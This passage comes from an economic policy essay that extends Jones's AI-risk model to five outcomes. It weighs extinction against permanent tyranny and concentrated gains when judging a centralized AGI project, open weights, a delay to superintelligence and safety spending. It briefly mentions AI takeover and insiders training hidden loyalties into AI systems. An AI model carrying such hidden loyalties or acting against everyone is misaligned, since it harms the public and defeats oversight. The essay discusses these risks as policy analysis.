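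Extinction causes slightly less than half of the loss. The other three outcomes together do as much harm as a 5.6% extinction risk, so the planner can accept only a 1.6% extinction risk on top of them, compared with 7.1% in Jones's two-outcome version. The planner would still refuse if any one of the three were replaced by prosperity.

If AI also halves mortality, prosperity becomes more valuable, and the status quo is worth only 0.696 of it. If survivors live longer in all four surviving outcomes, the expected value is 0.896 and the planner accepts. If only shared prosperity brings longer lives, the expected value is 0.82 and the planner still accepts. With longer lives for all survivors, a fall in mortality of only about 7%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 108, is enough to reverse the planner's refusal.

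The medical assumption is suspiciously strong. Even if shared prosperity were impossible and the four other outcomes kept their relative odds, giving extinction and tyranny a 12.5% chance each, the planner would still accept with mortality halved, at 0.74 against 0.696. Part of the reason is that life under a tyrant scores above death on this scale, so keeping the tyrant's subjects alive for two centuries counts as a benefit.

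### Trading one risk for another

Governments rarely face a single yes-or-no choice about AI. Most of the policies they can choose lower some risks and raise others, and the same values give rates of exchange. Compared with prosperity, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as

- 1.75 points of permanent tyranny,
- 7 points of rich disempowerment,
- about 16 points of concentrated gains.

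Suppose a government replaces competing AI companies with one centralized project, which cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 3% but raises the risk of tyranny from 5% to 10%. In the two-outcome model, the project raises expected value from 0.95 to 0.97. With five outcomes, it lowers expected value by about 0.009, because the lower extinction risk adds 0.02 and the higher tyranny risk subtracts 0.029. Counting tyranny as a kind of extinction would greatly overstate the loss, putting it at 0.03.

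The project would break even if it raised the risk of tyranny by 3.5 points. The result also depends on the tyranny being close to permanent. If the regime could fall and prosperity would follow, the centralized project comes out ahead when the regime's chance of falling is more than about 0.9% a year, or an average life of about 117 years. Even postwar monarchies fell at a rate of about 2% a year, so the case against this project holds only if AI makes regimes considerably harder to remove than those monarchies were.

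Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives arguments on both sides. A single project would have no Western rivals to race, so it could do more safety work. It would also have more money for security and fewer separate systems to defend, which should make its models harder to steal. But there would no longer be rival companies with the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct. Someone inside the project could more easily train hidden loyalties into its systems, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best AI to anyone else.

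A centralized project could operate under checks and balances, but Forethought points out that these would be policies that a powerful project could drop, whereas companies open up access because they have to compete. It also doubts that extinction risk would fall much, because China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. If extinction risk fell by only half a point, the project would do net harm if it raised the risk of tyranny by more than about 0.9 points.

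It tentatively concludes that centralization is probably bad on balance. It lists the trade-off between AI takeover and concentrated power, which it doesn't model, among the ways this conclusion could be wrong. It also argues that good and bad versions of one project differ more than one project differs from several, which fits the arithmetic. A project that only did the early training and safety tests, and had to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, might add one percentage point to the probability of tyranny. It would then be an improvement even when five outcomes are modelled.

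### Open models

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has the opposite effect on the risks. The Centre for Future Generations argues that open-weight models help prevent concentrated power but need strong defenses against misuse. Jones argues against wide access by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which he thinks have been manageable because so few people have them. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him asking whether anyone could prevent disaster "if eight billion people had access to the red button".

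If open models cut the risk of permanent tyranny by two percentage points, the gain is 0.011 on a scale where extinction is a loss of 1, so a 1.1-point rise in extinction risk would cancel it. Misuse seems more likely to kill some people than everyone, though, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity without harming the survivors would be only a tenth as bad as extinction. The planner would therefore accept a rise of up to 11 points in the risk of such a disaster. That seems too favorable to openness, and someone especially averse to many people dying at once would accept a much smaller rise. But a modeler who leaves out tyranny will always find that openness does harm, because the model then includes only the harms of openness and none of its benefits.

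The benefit of openness may also depend on timing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead that it determines what happens next. The project could return power to others by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. A government that wants openness as protection against tyranny would therefore need to secure it before any project gains such a lead.

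### Delay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a long delay to superintelligence. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, and make AI companies publish everything except their model weights. The plan aims to avoid both endings of the group's previous scenario, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

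The five-outcome calculation can give a rough estimate of the value of waiting ten years. Suppose that waiting halves the probability of all four worse outcomes, and that consumption grows by 2% a year in the meantime. Without medical gains, building the AI after ten years is worth 0.934, compared with 0.929 for never building it and 0.894 for building it now. A planner who would rather never build the AI than build it now would therefore narrowly prefer to build it after the delay. If AI halves mortality, however, waiting and building now are worth almost the same, at 0.895 and 0.896, because people keep dying at the old rate during the wait. A planner who expects great medical gains should therefore want a delay to cut the risk by more than half.

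That estimate of the loss from waiting assumes that nothing good happens during the wait. In *AI 2040*, AI systems as capable as the best human experts are working in secure data centers by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the choice as one between cancer cures in 2035 and machines that devour the solar system in 2033. If the cures do arrive early, most of the loss from waiting disappears.

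Astral Codex Ten also describes how a delay could go wrong. The agreement could collapse, as nuclear arms treaties have. China or America could hide about 1.5% of its chips and secretly train a dangerous AI, though the plan's designers think this would take more than a decade. As technology improves, ordinary research equipment might become enough to train one, and preventing that could require authoritarian measures. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the claim that controlling computing power amounts to dystopia among the expected objections. In the version of the model without medical gains, delay stops being worthwhile if enforcing it raises the probability of permanent tyranny by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

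A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more likely route to the same danger. The plan leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies, even though angry voters might want one. A government that controlled every data center for the sake of a treaty would be well placed to take them over.

Delay also carries a risk that the five outcomes leave out, because the status quo in this calculation is perfectly safe. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that grow while people wait. If the world without AI had a one-time 3.7% chance of extinction that AI would remove, the planner who refused the AI at 0.894 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

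### What Jones would spend

All these policies treat the risks as something to accept or trade. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high as 0.3%.

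He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and few people believe that 4% was exactly the right amount. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that people would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's output to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. The value of a life is a better argument for spending a lot. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and output per person is about $85,000 a year. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of output annually if it eliminated the risk.

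The model adds the question of how much risk the money removes. People choose what share s of their income to spend on safety for the next ten years. At the end of that period, either everyone dies or they live out their lives. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption (he now puts American consumption at $56,000 per person). Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

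In his full calculation, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the extinction risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. A whole year's output would remove half of that half, which Jones restates as a fall in the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With his numbers, the condition for the best share works out as

e^(6.93s) = K × (1 − s)², with K = 4.23

K is the value of the first dollar spent on safety, here $4.23. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which leaves an extinction risk of 0.67%. If K is below 1, it is best to spend nothing. In the baseline, this is the case when the extinction risk is below about 0.24%.

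When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk ranges from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people place modest value on one future generation the size of today's population. Jones then drew all the uncertain numbers at random ten million times, with the extinction risk between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws. In another 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In January 2026, according to Gilson, Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of output, which is over $310 billion a year in the United States, and called it "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

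The finding does not depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that democratic governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The weak point is the assumption about how well safety spending works. Jones assumes that spending a year's output would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely, but nobody has measured the true share. If it's usually near the bottom of the range, the best amount to spend would be zero much more often than one time in three. Pandemic spending bought vaccines that researchers could test within months, but nobody can test whether a safety program has prevented an AI takeover.

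### Spending against several dangers

In Jones's model, spending reduces only the risk of extinction. Suppose people also face a 1.75% chance of permanent tyranny, which is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction at the exchange rate above. The best amount to spend then depends on whether the same measure reduces both risks. The table uses Jones's baseline for everything else, and only the first row is his own result.

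| What the money does | Best share of output to spend |
|---|---|
| Reduces a 1% extinction risk | 15.8% |
| Reduces extinction and an equally costly tyranny risk with one measure | 23.2% |
| Reduces the same two risks with separate measures | 25.0%, half on each |
| Reduces extinction risk, but adds one point of tyranny for each point removed | 6.6% |
| The same, but adds two points of tyranny | 0% |

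A second danger raises total spending but doesn't double it, because each dollar people give up hurts more than the last. When each danger needs its own program, spending against extinction falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, and each program removes 58% of the risk that money could remove. A single program that works against both dangers removes 80% and costs less than the two separate programs combined.

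The difference matters most when each risk is small. If the risks of extinction and tyranny are each as bad as a 0.2% chance of extinction, K is 0.85 for each, and spending on a measure against only one of them isn't justified. A measure that reduces both has a K of 1.69 and justifies spending 5.9% of output. Agencies that assess the two risks separately could each be right, given the risk they assess, to reject a measure that is well worth funding because it reduces both.

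Some existing proposals might reduce several risks at once. Forethought favors better protection against model theft and checks for secretly trained loyalties, whether one project builds the AI or several do. Preventing theft would keep thieves from using a model to make a virus or stage a coup, and developers that fear theft less have less reason to race. The transparency described in *AI 2040* would let outsiders check AI systems for both dangerous goals and secret loyalties.

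Research on making AI do what its operators want reduces the risk that an AI acts against everybody, but it also gives a would-be dictator a more obedient tool. It could belong in the second row of the table or near the bottom, depending on who controls the AI.

Reducing inequality requires a different kind of spending. Turning the whole 20% chance of concentrated gains into shared prosperity adds 0.013 to the expected value, as much as removing 1.3 percentage points of extinction risk. Most of the money would go from owners to other people, so society as a whole would lose only what the government wasted. Jones raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. The same tax could pay for a dividend, but that would leave less for research.

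AI companies are unlikely to spend anything near these amounts by choice. Gilson reports that Jones compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, so it may as well stay in the race. Each company would also bear only a small part of the harm from extinction, and it might gain from some of the other outcomes. If the gains are concentrated, for example, its owners would be among the tenth who prosper, so they have less self-interested reason to pay to prevent that outcome than to prevent extinction.

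### Which results survive different assumptions

The advice on whether to build AI depends heavily on risk aversion, but the advice on the centralized project doesn't. This table repeats the five-outcome calculation for other values of γ, with the same probabilities, the same one-point loss from disempowerment and the same score of 3 for a year under tyranny.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI against status quo, no medical gains | AI against status quo, mortality halved | Effect of the centralized project |
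|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.73 against 0.07: accept | 0.73 against 0.05: accept | −0.029 |
| 2 | 0.894 against 0.929: refuse | 0.896 against 0.696: accept | −0.009 |
| 3 | 0.903 against 0.974: refuse | 0.904 against 0.731: accept | −0.007 |

The refusal at γ = 2 also depends on the probabilities, and cutting those of the four worse outcomes by a third reverses it. With mortality halved, the planner accepts however much those four probabilities rise, as long as their relative odds stay the same. But that acceptance depends on how people are counted. In harsimony's variant, where extra people add less and less to welfare, the tolerable extinction risk was only 8%. The four worse outcomes reduce welfare about as much as a 10% extinction risk, so a planner with that view would probably refuse again.

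Judging the centralized project takes fewer inputs than deciding whether to build AI at all. If the tyranny is permanent and its subjects get the same medicine as everybody else, the discount rate and the size of the medical gains don't affect the comparison, because they change the value of prosperity and tyranny in the same proportion. A planner who can't decide whether AI is worth building can still compare two ways of building it by estimating how bad the tyranny would be, how long it would last, and how far each plan would move the two probabilities.
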